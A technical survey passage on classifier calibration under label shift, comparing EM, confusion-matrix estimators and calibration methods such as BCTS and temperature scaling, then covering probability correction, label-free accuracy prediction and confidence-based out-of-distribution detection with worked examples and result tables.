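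Without calibration, the estimated target proportion of a typical class is off by about 0.9 percentage points, compared with about 0.15 points with BCTS. The uncalibrated estimates were therefore already good enough for many purposes, although more data would not have improved them much. Quadrupling $n$ from 2,000 to 8,000 lowered the error of uncalibrated MLLS by only 24%, while the error of soft BBSE fell by 70%. We would expect this if miscalibration causes most of the error in MLLS and sampling causes most of it in BBSE.

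Temperature scaling lowered NLL by 0.007, and BCTS lowered it by 0.027. With either method, any fall in NLL is a fall in calibration loss, so temperature scaling left about three quarters of the calibration loss that BCTS removed. Judged by ECE, however, the two methods seemed to do equally well.

Temperature scaling was far more useful on CIFAR-100. The next table gives results for $\alpha = 0.1$ and $n = 10{,}000$. It includes soft RLLS for comparison because that was the best of the confusion-matrix methods.

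| Calibration | ECE | NLL | MLLS error | Soft RLLS error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 1.727 | 1.716 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.2% | 1.281 | 0.305 | 0.227 |
| NBVS | 2.3% | 1.234 | 0.143 | 0.230 |
| BCTS | 2.9% | 1.227 | 0.116 | 0.236 |
| Vector scaling | 2.5% | 1.224 | 0.086 | 0.224 |

The networks had an ECE of 20%, and a single temperature can correct most of an error that large if the error is mainly a matter of scale. Temperature scaling reduced NLL by 89% as much as vector scaling did, and the weight error by 87% as much. But MLLS beat RLLS only with a class-by-class correction. NBVS had the lowest ECE but a higher weight error than BCTS or vector scaling.

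Temperature scaling can also make the estimates worse. When one class made up 90% of the CIFAR-10 target, with $n = 8{,}000$, temperature scaling raised the error from 0.038 to 0.042, and BCTS lowered it to 0.0007. In the same test on MNIST, temperature scaling lowered the error from 0.0032 to 0.0009, and BCTS lowered it to 0.0003.

More accurate weights do not necessarily make predictions much more accurate. Alexandari and colleagues used the estimated weights to correct each prediction on the target data. In the CIFAR-10 setting of the first table, the correction raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points without calibration, 5.5 with temperature scaling and 5.8 with BCTS. The 36-fold fall in weight error therefore increased the accuracy gain by less than half a point.

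Something other than adaptation to the shift probably contributed to the accuracy gains on CIFAR-100. Correcting the predictions raised accuracy by 14 points without calibration and by 24 to 25 points with any of the four methods. With calibration, the gain was still about 21 points at $\alpha = 10$, where most of the true weights lie between 0.7 and 1.3, and weights that close to 1 should change few predictions.

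### Source proportions in the retinal data

Systematic bias makes EM sensitive to how one sets the source proportions. The table shows how large this effect can be in the retinal data, giving the median percentage-point change in accuracy from correcting the predictions when the target is 50% healthy and $n = 1{,}500$.

| Calibration | Counted labels | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.4 | +2.2 |
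| Temperature scaling | −65.3 | +2.7 |
| NBVS | −4.6 | +4.2 |
| BCTS | +4.6 | +4.6 |
| Vector scaling | +4.6 | +4.6 |

With temperature scaling and counted labels, the correction lowered accuracy by 65 points. When the target was 90% healthy, it lowered accuracy by 92 points, so the corrected classifier must have labelled nearly all the healthy eyes as diseased. Using the average prediction instead of counted labels, the correction raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points in both cases.

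Alexandari and colleagues suspect that the damage comes from dividing by small source proportions. For example, if a disease grade makes up 2% of the source but receives an average probability of 4%, EM's first update doubles its weight even without a shift. Softening an overconfident classifier's outputs tends to move probability from common classes to rare ones, which may be why temperature scaling did so much worse here than no calibration.

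The two choices gave the same median accuracy with both BCTS and vector scaling. This follows from the derivative above, because giving each class its own constant makes the average prediction match the label counts on the held-out data.

Without such constants, the average prediction is sometimes the worse choice. In the tests of LEIP described earlier, EM estimated the weights more accurately with counted labels than with the average prediction on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST when the classifier was uncalibrated or had only temperature scaling. The retinal results show that counted labels can fail badly, but not that they do so on every dataset. Fitting the constants removes the need to choose between the two.

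### Choosing a method by NLL instead of ECE

One can choose a calibration method without target labels by comparing methods on labelled source data. In each trial, Alexandari and colleagues picked the method with the lowest NLL on unshifted test data and, separately, the one with the lowest ECE, then compared how well EM performed with each.

Choosing the calibration method by NLL usually worked better than choosing it by ECE. On CIFAR-10 with mild shifts ($\alpha = 10$) and $n = 8{,}000$, choosing by NLL gained 0.84 points of accuracy, and choosing by ECE gained 0.24. The median gain for temperature scaling was also 0.24, which suggests that it often had the lowest ECE. When one class made up 90% of the target, the squared error in the weights was 59 times higher when the method was chosen by ECE. On CIFAR-100, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $n = 10{,}000$, choosing by ECE gave an error of 0.143,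 the same as the median for NBVS, and choosing by NLL gave 0.086, the same as the median for vector scaling.

Choosing the calibration method by ECE sometimes gave a larger accuracy gain than choosing it by NLL. On CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $n = 4{,}000$, the median gains were 5.85 points with ECE and 5.78 with NLL. A method with lower NLL can also have a higher weight error. On the retinal data with 1,500 calibration images, NBVS had a lower NLL than temperature scaling (0.539 against 0.568), but when the target was 90% healthy, its weight error was higher (0.080 against 0.053). It was also higher than with no calibration (0.057). This can happen because NLL measures average error over the source, while the weight error depends on which classes become common in the target.

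### When calibration helps little

When the shift is mild, there is less bias for calibration to remove. With $\alpha = 10$, most CIFAR-10 classes make up between 7% and 13% of the target. At $n = 8{,}000$, BCTS lowered the MLLS error from 0.00060 to 0.00047, the same error as uncalibrated soft BBSE. At $n = 2{,}000$, BCTS lowered the MLLS error by 16%, while temperature scaling slightly raised it.

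On CIFAR-100, MLLS had a higher error than RLLS under mild shifts. With $n = 10{,}000$, the MLLS error was 0.363 without calibration, 0.139 with temperature scaling and 0.088 with BCTS. Soft RLLS with BCTS had an error of 0.073. Assuming no shift and setting every weight to 1 would give an expected error of about 0.099. MLLS was therefore worse than ignoring the shift when the network was uncalibrated or temperature-scaled, and only slightly better than ignoring it with BCTS. RLLS benefits from its penalty, which favours weights close to 1.

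Small calibration sets are another difficulty, because methods with more parameters need more labels. In a set of 500 retinal images, about 135 show disease, and these are split across four grades. When the target was 50% healthy, the weight error was 0.35 without calibration, 0.40 with BCTS, 0.47 with temperature scaling and 0.53 with vector scaling. The first three had almost equal median ranks, so the evidence that BCTS and temperature scaling didn't help is stronger than the evidence that they did harm. Adapting to the shift still raised accuracy by 3.8 points with BCTS, compared with 2.0 without calibration. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and severe shifts, the two methods with constants, BCTS and vector scaling, both helped greatly, but BCTS had a lower error (0.00037 against 0.00061). With 4,000 images, vector scaling did about as well as BCTS.

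Confusion-matrix methods have less to gain because miscalibration doesn't bias them. Hard BBSE gives the same answer after temperature scaling, since the predicted classes don't change. On CIFAR-10, calibration made little difference to soft BBSE, and BCTS slightly raised its error in the severe-shift setting. On CIFAR-100, however, BCTS reduced the error of soft BBSE from 0.443 to 0.304, and on the retinal data with a 90% healthy target and 1,500 images, from 0.026 to 0.014. Calibration can help even an estimator that doesn't require true probabilities, by making the average outputs less noisy or separating the classes better.

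### A reassessment on news stories

Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2020) provide the strongest evidence against relying on calibration and EM, in *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*. They used Reuters news stories on 37 topics and four types of classifier: support vector machines, logistic regression, naive Bayes and random forests. In each run, they drew random class proportions independently for a training set of 1,000 stories and a test set of another 1,000. They ran 129,500 experiments with two classes and 14,000 with 5 to 37 classes.

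They calibrated with Platt scaling, using cross-validation on the training stories instead of a separate calibration set. They took EM's source proportions from the training labels and compared EM with counting the same classifier's predictions. The table shows normalised absolute error, which runs from 0 to 1 and, with many classes, is close to total variation distance. Each figure is an average over classifiers. The calibrated columns include support vector machines, which produce no probabilities without calibration.

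| Classes | Counting, calibrated | EM, calibrated | Counting, uncalibrated | EM, uncalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.046 | 0.079 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.044 |
| 20 | 0.021 | 0.049 | 0.021 | 0.091 |
| 37 | 0.022 | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.137 |

With two classes, EM lowered the error by 43.5% when the classifiers were calibrated and raised it by 72.7% when they were not. With more classes, calibrated EM was still better than uncalibrated EM, but both had higher error than counting. With 37 classes, calibrated EM's error was 251% higher than counting's. Averaged over the calibrated classifiers, EM's correction of the predicted probabilities improved their Brier score by 28% with two classes and worsened it by 72% with 37.

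Esuli and colleagues found that EM tended to set the proportions of many classes to zero and divide the data among a few. They measured the evenness of the proportions by entropy, scaled so that 1 means perfectly even. With 37 classes, this entropy averaged 0.94 for the true proportions but between 0.35 and 0.51 for EM's estimates with calibrated classifiers. EM took an average of 17 iterations with two classes and 415 with 37, and 9% of calibrated runs with 37 classes had not converged after 1,000. Because the likelihood is concave, this slow convergence suggests that it was nearly flat in some directions, so small errors in the predicted probabilities could have changed the estimate substantially.

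These results seem to contradict the success of MLLS on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but the experiments differ in several ways, including the amount of data. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained on tens of thousands of images and calibrated on another 7,000 to 10,000. The Reuters classifiers had 1,000 stories for both training and calibration. With 37 classes and random class proportions, the rarest class would typically have had only one or two training stories, too few to learn the class or calibrate its probabilities.

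The calibration methods also differ. With two classes, Platt scaling is close to BCTS, and the text results agree with the image results. With more classes, Platt scaling fits each class separately, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to one can bring back systematic bias. If the source proportions come from labels, that bias can distort EM's estimates, as in the retinal experiment. All these factors changed together in the Reuters experiments, so it is unclear which one caused the failure.

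The failure was also smaller in absolute terms than the percentages suggest. Counting was already accurate on these stories, with an error of about 0.02, so EM had little room to improve on it. Still, a user with many classes and few labels would have done better by counting. Esuli and colleagues recommend EM only when the classifier is calibrated, there are about five classes or fewer, and the shift is large enough. The shift condition comes from their results on corrected probabilities, which improved with the size of the shift. They found no significant relationship between shift size and the benefit to the estimated proportions.

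### Competitions and later comparisons

EM has performed better in other work on quantification. *QuaPy* (2021), which describes a quantification library, calls it one of the most effective methods in many experiments. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) found that errors were much higher on average with more than two classes, but that EM was among the strongest methods in that setting, while methods based on counting predictions did poorly. *Multi-Label Quantification* (2022) reports that EM performed best in a recent quantification competition. EM can therefore work with many classes, so the Reuters result seems to reflect particular conditions more than a general limit.

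Results from LeQua, a quantification competition, suggest that calibration can worsen label-shift estimates. The organisers ran EM on logistic regression with Platt scaling. *Kernel Density Estimation for Multiclass Quantification* (2024) later ran EM on the same data without calibration and obtained much better results. Adding BCTS gave no further improvement. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that logistic regression is already fairly well calibrated. It minimises NLL and normally includes a constant for each class, as BCTS does, so it has little systematic bias for BCTS to remove.

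The Reuters experiments show that this explanation doesn't cover every case. Platt scaling reduced EM's error on logistic regression from 0.013 to 0.002 with two classes, but raised it from 0.003 to 0.009 with five. Whether logistic regression needs recalibration seems to depend on the data, so comparing NLL on held-out labeled data before and after recalibration is safer than assuming either answer.

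More recent evidence still favours BCTS for neural networks. In the 2026 tests of LEIP on CIFAR-10, BCTS reduced EM's error far more than temperature scaling did when the source proportions came from the average prediction. These tests used small images, and the evidence for larger models is less direct. In the language-model study by Iqbal and colleagues, average predictions were far from the true class proportions on financial news sentiment. A constant for each class would remove that bias, but fitting these constants requires labelled examples, which a user of an untrained classifier may not have.

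Calibration cannot help if the label-shift assumption does not hold. Molinari, Esuli and Sebastiani (2022), in *Active learning and the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker algorithm*, studied training sets built by active learning, in which a classifier's scores determine which documents people label next. EM failed to improve the probabilities on Reuters stories. They attribute the failure to how the selected documents were distributed, not to how much the class proportions had changed. If selection favours certain documents within a class, the inputs in that class no longer have the same distribution in the source and target, and even perfect source probabilities lead to the wrong likelihood.

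Newer methods such as KDEy also avoid the need for calibrated outputs. Moreo writes that EM behaves "extremely well" but that KDEy has done better in recent evaluations. KDEy uses labelled source data to estimate a smooth distribution of the classifier's probability vectors for each class, then finds the mixture of these distributions that best matches the target. This keeps more detail than a confusion matrix and doesn't treat the outputs as true probabilities, but it needs enough labelled examples of every class to estimate the distributions.

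## Correcting probabilities and predicting accuracy after the shift

A clinic that learns that 10% of its patients are ill, instead of 50%, also wants the right probability for each patient and an estimate of how often its classifier is now wrong. Under label shift, a short formula corrects the probabilities, but it requires correct source probabilities and correct shift weights. Miscalibration can make both inaccurate.

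### Multiplying by the shift weights

Bayes' rule gives the probability of class $y$ for a target input $x$:

$$p_t(y \mid x) = \frac{p_t(x \mid y)\,p_t(y)}{p_t(x)} = \frac{p_s(x \mid y)\,p_t(y)}{p_t(x)} = w(y)\,p_s(y \mid x)\,\frac{p_s(x)}{p_t(x)}$$

The second step uses the label-shift assumption, and the third rewrites $p_s(x \mid y)$ with Bayes' rule on the source. The ratio $p_s(x)/p_t(x)$ is the same for every class, so we can drop it and rescale the results to add up to one:

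$$p_t(y \mid x) = \frac{w(y)\,p_s(y \mid x)}{\sum_j w(j)\,p_s(j \mid x)}$$

The correction multiplies each class probability by its shift weight, then divides each product by the sum of the products. EM does the same in its E-step, using its current estimate of the weights.

With two classes, the correction multiplies the odds, as Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) write it in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. In the running example, a signal appears in 80% of positives and 20% of negatives, and positives make up 50% of the source and 10% of the target. When the signal is present, a calibrated classifier outputs 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. The shift weights are 0.2 for positives and 1.8 for negatives, so the correction divides the odds by nine. The new odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31. Counting gives the same answer, since 26 of every 100 target inputs show the signal and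 8 of those 26 are positive. Without the signal, the correction lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.027.

As in the consistency proof, the output vector $z = f(x)$ can replace the input. If the classifier is canonically calibrated on the source, then $p_s(y \mid z) = z_y$. Correcting $z$ with the true shift weights then gives exactly the class frequencies among target inputs with output $z$, so the corrected classifier is canonically calibrated on the target.

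Top-label calibration does not carry over in this way. The earlier classifier outputs 0.8 with the signal and 0.2 without it, while the true frequencies of positives are 0.9 and 0.3. Its ECE on the source is zero. If the share of positives falls from 60% to 20%, correcting with the true weights turns 0.8 into 0.4, but 60% of target inputs with the signal are positive. The corrected classifier therefore predicts "negative" for inputs with the signal with a confidence of 0.6 and is right 40% of the time. Its ECE on the target is 0.07.

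Classwise calibration can also fail when there are three or more classes. For the first input in the earlier three-class counterexample, correcting with the true weights gives class 2 a probability of 0.118, although its true frequency is 0.042.

### How one fault causes two errors

Suppose the classifier in the running example is overconfident and outputs 0.95 for inputs with the signal. MLLS estimates 23.3% positives from these outputs because they overstate the signal's reliability. The table shows the corrected probability that an input with the signal is positive.

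| Output with signal | Corrected with true proportion, 10% | Corrected with estimate, 23.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (calibrated) | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 (overconfident) | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The correct probability is 0.31, but the overconfident classifier with its own estimate gives 0.85. The classifier's wrong output multiplies the odds by 4.75 and the wrong weights multiply them by another 2.7, so the final odds are 13 times too high. BBSE would correctly estimate 10% from the same classifier, but this corrects only the weights, and the result is still 0.68. Recalibrating on labelled source data before running MLLS removes both errors.

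An underconfident classifier can become completely certain after correction. With an output of 0.7, MLLS estimates that the target contains no positives, so every corrected probability of being positive is zero. The corrected predictions are wrong for 31% of the inputs with the signal.

Averaging the corrected probabilities over the target would not reveal the problem, because EM stops only when that average equals its estimate. For the overconfident classifier, both are 23.3%.

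Whether the error matters depends on the decision. Suppose the clinic treats anyone whose corrected probability is above 0.5. If 10% of the target is positive, this requires a source output above 0.9. The overconfident output of 0.95 exceeds that threshold but the calibrated output of 0.8 does not, so even with the true weights, the overconfident classifier leads the clinic to treat everyone with the signal. If 30% of the target is positive, the threshold falls to 0.7, and the clinic treats everyone with the signal whichever classifier it uses.

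Flores and colleagues therefore argue that a classifier need not be calibrated everywhere. If we know the target proportion, the classifier only has to put inputs on the correct side of one threshold. If we know only that the proportion lies between 10% and 30%, the classifier has to be calibrated between 0.7 and 0.9.

### Checking calibration without target labels

An ordinary calibration check on the target needs labels. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, avoid this by estimating the target frequencies from the source. For each class $y$, they sort inputs into bins by the probability the classifier gives to $y$. The estimated frequency of class $y$ among target inputs in bin $B$ is

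$$\hat p_t(y \mid B) = \frac{\hat w(y) \times \text{share of source inputs that are in } B \text{ and belong to } y}{\text{share of target inputs that are in } B}$$

The numerator needs only source labels, and the denominator needs only the classifier's outputs on the target. Comparing this frequency with the predicted probability in each bin estimates classwise calibration error. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) had derived a version for the whole probability vector, although its experiments also measured error class by class.

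In the running example, positives with the signal make up 40% of the source, and 26% of the target shows the signal. With the true weight of 0.2, the estimated frequency is $0.2 \times 0.4/0.26 = 0.31$, which is correct and shows that an output of 0.95 is far too high. The average gap over all target inputs is 0.18. With the weight of 0.47 that MLLS derives from the overconfident outputs, the estimated frequency is 0.72 and the average gap is only 0.07, so the wrong weight makes the classifier look much better calibrated than it is.

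Popordanoska and colleagues therefore mostly take their weights from RLLS, the regularised confusion-matrix estimator, which does not need calibrated outputs. The choice of estimator matters most when classes are rare. On a version of CIFAR-100 in which about half the classes had fewer than 30 source examples, the true calibration error of one network was 65.7 on their scale. The estimate was 64.0 with RLLS weights, 63.1 with EM and BCTS, 96.6 with ELSA, and over 134,000 with BBSE. With the true weights it was 65.6, so nearly all the estimation error came from the weights.

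The method also needs enough samples. On images of lymph-node tissue, its estimates followed the true error closely even when the ratio of negatives to positives changed from 5:1 to 1:4, but they were too high with only 1,000 samples. Popordanoska and colleagues suggest about 4,000 for an accurate estimate.

LaSCal then chooses the temperature that minimises the estimated error on the target. The table compares it with alternatives on target datasets where all classes are equally common. The figures are classwise calibration errors based on squared gaps, summed over classes, multiplied by 100 and averaged over four models. Amazon contains product reviews rated one to five stars, and iWildCam contains photographs of wild animals.

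| Dataset | None | Temperature scaling on source | EM with BCTS | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.62 | 4.88 | 4.39 | 4.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.47 | 28.54 | 26.43 | 5.87 |
| Amazon | 19.19 | 6.10 | 3.05 | 3.38 |
| iWildCam | 19.36 | 17.33 | 19.31 | 14.71 |

LaSCal beat source temperature scaling on every dataset, but EM with BCTS did slightly better than LaSCal on CIFAR-10 and Amazon. LaSCal had the lowest average top-label calibration error on Amazon and iWildCam.

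The large gain on CIFAR-100 is harder to interpret because LaSCal's temperatures were much higher than those of related methods. Popordanoska and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation. With 100 equally common classes, a very high temperature pushes every probability towards 1%, so the predictions approach those of the calibrated but useless constant classifier described earlier. NLL or the Brier score would show how much information the softened probabilities keep.

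Temperature scaling also cannot replace shift weights. In the running example, the temperature that minimises the squared gap turns 0.95 into 0.8, which is the correct probability for the source. The target requires 0.31, but no temperature can lower that output below 0.5, because temperature scaling never changes which class is most probable.

### Predicting accuracy from confidence

If a classifier is top-label calibrated on the target, its average confidence there equals its accuracy. In the running example, the correctly adjusted classifier predicts "negative" for every input, with a confidence of 0.69 when the signal is present and 0.97 when it is absent. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 90%. The overconfident classifier, corrected with its own estimate, has an average confidence of 95%, but its accuracy is 80% because it still predicts "positive" whenever the signal appears.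 Average confidence can therefore be a poor estimate of accuracy even after a correction for label shift.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) relies less on calibration. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents the method, using "out-of-distribution" to mean shifted data, not necessarily inputs from unknown classes. ATC sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source inputs above it equals the source accuracy. If the source accuracy is 80% and 80% of source inputs have a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 65% of target inputs exceed 0.7, ATC predicts a target accuracy of 65%.

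Squaring every confidence would change ATC's threshold from 0.7 to 0.49 but leave its accuracy estimate unchanged. ATC can therefore work with an overconfident classifier, but the share of target examples above the same threshold must match the classifier's accuracy on the target, and unlabelled data cannot confirm that it does. ATC estimates how many predictions are wrong without having to identify them. Across several image datasets and kinds of shift, its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods.

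A third approach, difference of confidences (DoC), predicts accuracy from the change in average confidence between source and target. The version that Moreo tested fits a regression relating this change to accuracy, using labelled source data resampled to imitate the expected shift. The regression can correct for consistent overconfidence.

Under label shift, one can also predict accuracy without using confidence, because the share of each class that the classifier labels correctly stays the same. Target accuracy is the average of these shares, weighted by the new class proportions. LEAP, another method in Moreo's comparison, extends this idea to the full table of true and predicted classes. Flores and colleagues apply the same reweighting to a classifier after correcting it for a known target proportion. In the running example, their measure gives 90% for the calibrated classifier and 80%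 for the overconfident one, a difference caused by the miscalibration.

### Three problems with one solution

Moreo proves that, for two classes, a perfect solution to any one of three problems would solve the other two. The problems are calibrating a classifier on a given unlabelled set, estimating the proportion of positives in it, and predicting the classifier's accuracy on it. The proofs assume an oracle that gives the right answer for any set, including any subset of the target.

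- **From calibration to proportions.** Averaging the calibrated probabilities gives the proportion of positives.
- **From calibration to accuracy.** One separates the inputs the classifier labels positive from those it labels negative and calibrates on each group. The average probability of being positive in the first group, and of being negative in the second, gives the accuracy in each.
- **From proportions to calibration.** One groups inputs by the classifier's output and replaces each output with the proportion of positives in its group.
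- **From accuracy to proportions.** Accuracy among predicted positives is the share of them that are truly positive. One minus the accuracy among predicted negatives is the share of those that are truly positive. Weighting the two shares by group size gives the overall proportion.

The two remaining proofs chain these steps. In the running example, the uncorrected classifier labels 26% of target inputs positive. Its accuracy is 30.8% on those inputs and 97.3% on the rest, so the true proportion of positives is $0.26 \times 0.308 + 0.74 \times 0.027 = 10\%$.

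Calibration in these proofs means calibration on the target. The running example's outputs of 0.8 and 0.2 are perfectly calibrated on the source, but averaging them over the target gives 35.6% positives instead of 10%. We can calibrate on the source using labelled source data and then use the calibrated outputs in MLLS, but calibrating on the target is as hard as estimating its class proportions.

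### Which borrowed methods worked

The proofs suggest replacing each oracle with a real method designed for another problem. Moreo tested such combinations on binary tasks, using 100 target samples of 250 inputs each per setting. For label shift, he resampled ten tabular datasets to random class proportions and used four types of classifier. For covariate shift, he trained three small language models on one set of reviews (IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes or Yelp) and gradually mixed in reviews from another. The table lists the methods with the best average ranks.

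| Task | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration on the target | EM with BCTS, EM, DMCal (all borrowed) | DoC, averaging outputs, soft BBSE (all borrowed) |
| Class proportions | KDEy, soft BBSE, EM with BCTS | TransCal (borrowed) |
| Accuracy | LEAP, DoC | DoC, ATC, averaging outputs (the last borrowed) |

Calibration benefited most from methods borrowed from other tasks. Under label shift, EM with BCTS beat all four dedicated calibration methods at once in 44% of samples, compared with the 20% expected by chance. LaSCal was the best of the four and did especially well with naive Bayes, a classifier known for poor calibration. It was also the only strong method whose ranking fell when Moreo used the Brier score instead of calibration error.

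Calibrating the outputs with LaSCal before running EM often made EM unstable. Moreo suggests this is probably because EM needs probabilities calibrated on the source, while LaSCal calibrates them on the target.

DMCal, which Moreo introduced, avoids the double error described above. It makes one histogram of outputs for source positives and another for source negatives, and finds the mixture of the two that best matches the target. Each bin's new probability is the share of positives in the mixture. In the running example, the bin containing inputs with the signal holds 80% of positives and 20% of negatives. With 10% positives, the new probability is $0.08/(0.08+0.18) = 0.31$, whether the classifier originally output 0.8 or 0.95. (The full method also smooths the results.)

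Applying an estimator to one bin at a time worked less well under label shift, and the running example suggests why. Every target input with the signal is predicted positive. A confusion-matrix correction based on the whole source would estimate $(1 - 0.2)/(0.8 - 0.2) = 133\%$ positives in this group, when the truth is 31%. The oracle in Moreo's proof handles such a subset perfectly, but a real estimator learns error rates that no longer apply once we select inputs by the classifier's output.

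Under covariate shift, $p(y \mid x)$ stays fixed, so correct source probabilities need no adjustment, and many of the rankings reverse as a result. None of the dedicated calibration methods beat ordinary Platt scaling on source data. Averaging outputs within each bin did well, although it does little more than smooth them.

TransCal, a calibration method for covariate shift, gave the best estimates of class proportions. But all three review datasets contain equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Always answering 50% would have produced an average error of only about 2.5 percentage points, so these tests provide little evidence about covariate shifts that also change the class proportions.

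Methods designed to predict accuracy usually still did so best. EM predicted it poorly under covariate shift. For one model trained on IMDb and tested on Rotten Tomatoes, EM misjudged accuracy by 72 points on average, and BCTS reduced this average error to 13. DoC did well in nearly every comparison, but Moreo acknowledges that choosing its resampling procedure to suit the type of shift may have given it an advantage. No method fully compensated for severe covariate shift.

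### Agreement between models

We can also predict accuracy from how often several models disagree. Suppose that, on each input in some group, 80% of an ensemble's members predict one class and 20% predict another, and that the true labels in the group split in the same proportions. Two members chosen at random disagree 32% of the time, and a randomly chosen member is wrong equally often. If the ensemble is calibrated in this sense, its disagreement rate equals its members' average error rate, so we can estimate that error rate without labels.

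Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, found that agreement can be useful even when calibration is poor. They compared ten methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They judged each method by the rank correlation between its scores and the models' true accuracies, so a method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still get a perfect correlation of 1.

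| Dataset | ATC | DoC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and toys) | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| RxRx1 (cell images from new experiments) | 0.98 | −0.74 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images from new hospitals) | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays of one patient group) | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 |

Calibration error was much higher on RxRx1 than on ImageNet-R, yet ranking the models by agreement worked better on RxRx1. Two datasets cannot establish how calibration affects agreement in general, but they show that a good ranking does not require good calibration. Ranking models is also easier than estimating each model's accuracy, the task for which the equality between disagreement and error would matter.

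DoC did much worse in Yu and colleagues' experiments than in Moreo's. Yu and colleagues used the raw change in average confidence, without a regression. This change relates to how much accuracy a model loses, so a weak model that loses little can rank above a strong model that loses more.

ATC achieved correlations above 0.7 on 19 of the 29 datasets, agreement on 20, and DoC on five. ATC and agreement stayed below 0.5 on all three datasets chosen because models tend to learn a misleading association from them. DoC reached 0.83 on one of these, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, but did poorly on the other two. In one of those, a set of face photographs called CelebA, most blond people in the training data are women, and models often confidently classify blond men as not blond. Neither ATC nor agreement can easily detect such errors, because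 the models are confident and tend to make the same mistake. On Camelyon17 and CheXpert, agreement was negatively correlated with accuracy, so the model with the highest agreement score would usually have been one of the less accurate ones.

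## What calibration can and cannot change in confidence-based OOD detection

Label-shift estimation assumes that every target input belongs to one of the classifier's training classes. OOD detection looks for inputs that break this assumption, often using the classifier's confidence. Calibration affects how many inputs fall below a fixed confidence cut-off, but it may leave their ranking by confidence unchanged. Calibration on source data also gives no guarantee for inputs unlike that data.

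### The MSP detector and its variants

The MSP detector of Hendrycks and Gimpel accepts an input if its largest softmax probability is above a threshold and flags it as OOD otherwise. In one test, a network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. A cut-off of 0.9 would probably have accepted much of the noise. The AUROC was still 0.90, because the network was usually even more confident on real digits.

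Three common variants replace the MSP with another score. The table shows all four scores for two sets of logits.

| Score | Formula | Logits 2, 1, 0 | Logits 7, 6, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | $\max_k p_k$ | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Maximum logit | $\max_k z_k$ | 2 | 7 |
| Negative energy | $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$ | 2.41 | 7.41 |

High entropy suggests that an input is OOD, as do low values of the other three scores. The second set of logits is the first with 5 added to each. Softmax gives the same probabilities for both sets, so only the maximum logit and the energy differ between them.

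Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that softmax throws away useful information. Taking the logarithm of the MSP gives

$$\log \mathrm{MSP} = \max_k z_k - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other can cancel the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In one of the paper's examples, the MSP was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number, but the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. Over six OOD datasets, using energy instead of the MSP lowered the average FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 network from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the measure.

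Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, recommend the maximum logit when there are many similar classes. A network may recognise a dog easily but split the probability among several breeds, which lowers the MSP. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct, the maximum logit barely changed the average AUROC (0.902 against 0.901). On Places365, which has 365 types of scene, it raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86. Temperature scaling can't change how inputs rank by maximum logit, because it divides every maximum logit by the same number.

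*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, a 2025 review, still lists the maximum logit, entropy and energy among the main scores computed from logits.

### Two classes: the ranking stays the same

With two classes, the MSP depends only on the gap $g$ between the larger and smaller logit. At temperature $T$,

$$\mathrm{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

For any positive $T$, this increases with $g$, so an input with a larger gap has a higher MSP at every temperature and the ranking never changes. Temperature scaling therefore does not change AUROC or FPR95, which depend only on the ranking.

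Temperature scaling does change the probabilities themselves. A gap of 3 gives an MSP of 0.95 at temperature 1 and 0.82 at temperature 2, so a system with a fixed cut-off of 0.9 would accept the input before scaling and reject it afterwards. An input passes this cut-off if its gap is greater than $T \log 9$, or about $2.2T$.

For example, suppose four familiar inputs have gaps of 7, 6, 5 and 3, and four unfamiliar ones have gaps of 5.5, 4, 2 and 1. The table shows how many pass a confidence cut-off of 0.9.

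| Temperature | Gap needed | Familiar inputs accepted | Unfamiliar inputs accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.81 |

At the higher temperatures, the detector rejects more unfamiliar inputs, but it also rejects more familiar ones. Raising the cut-off would do the same. A cut-off of 0.988 at temperature 1 gives exactly the same decisions as a cut-off of 0.9 at temperature 2.

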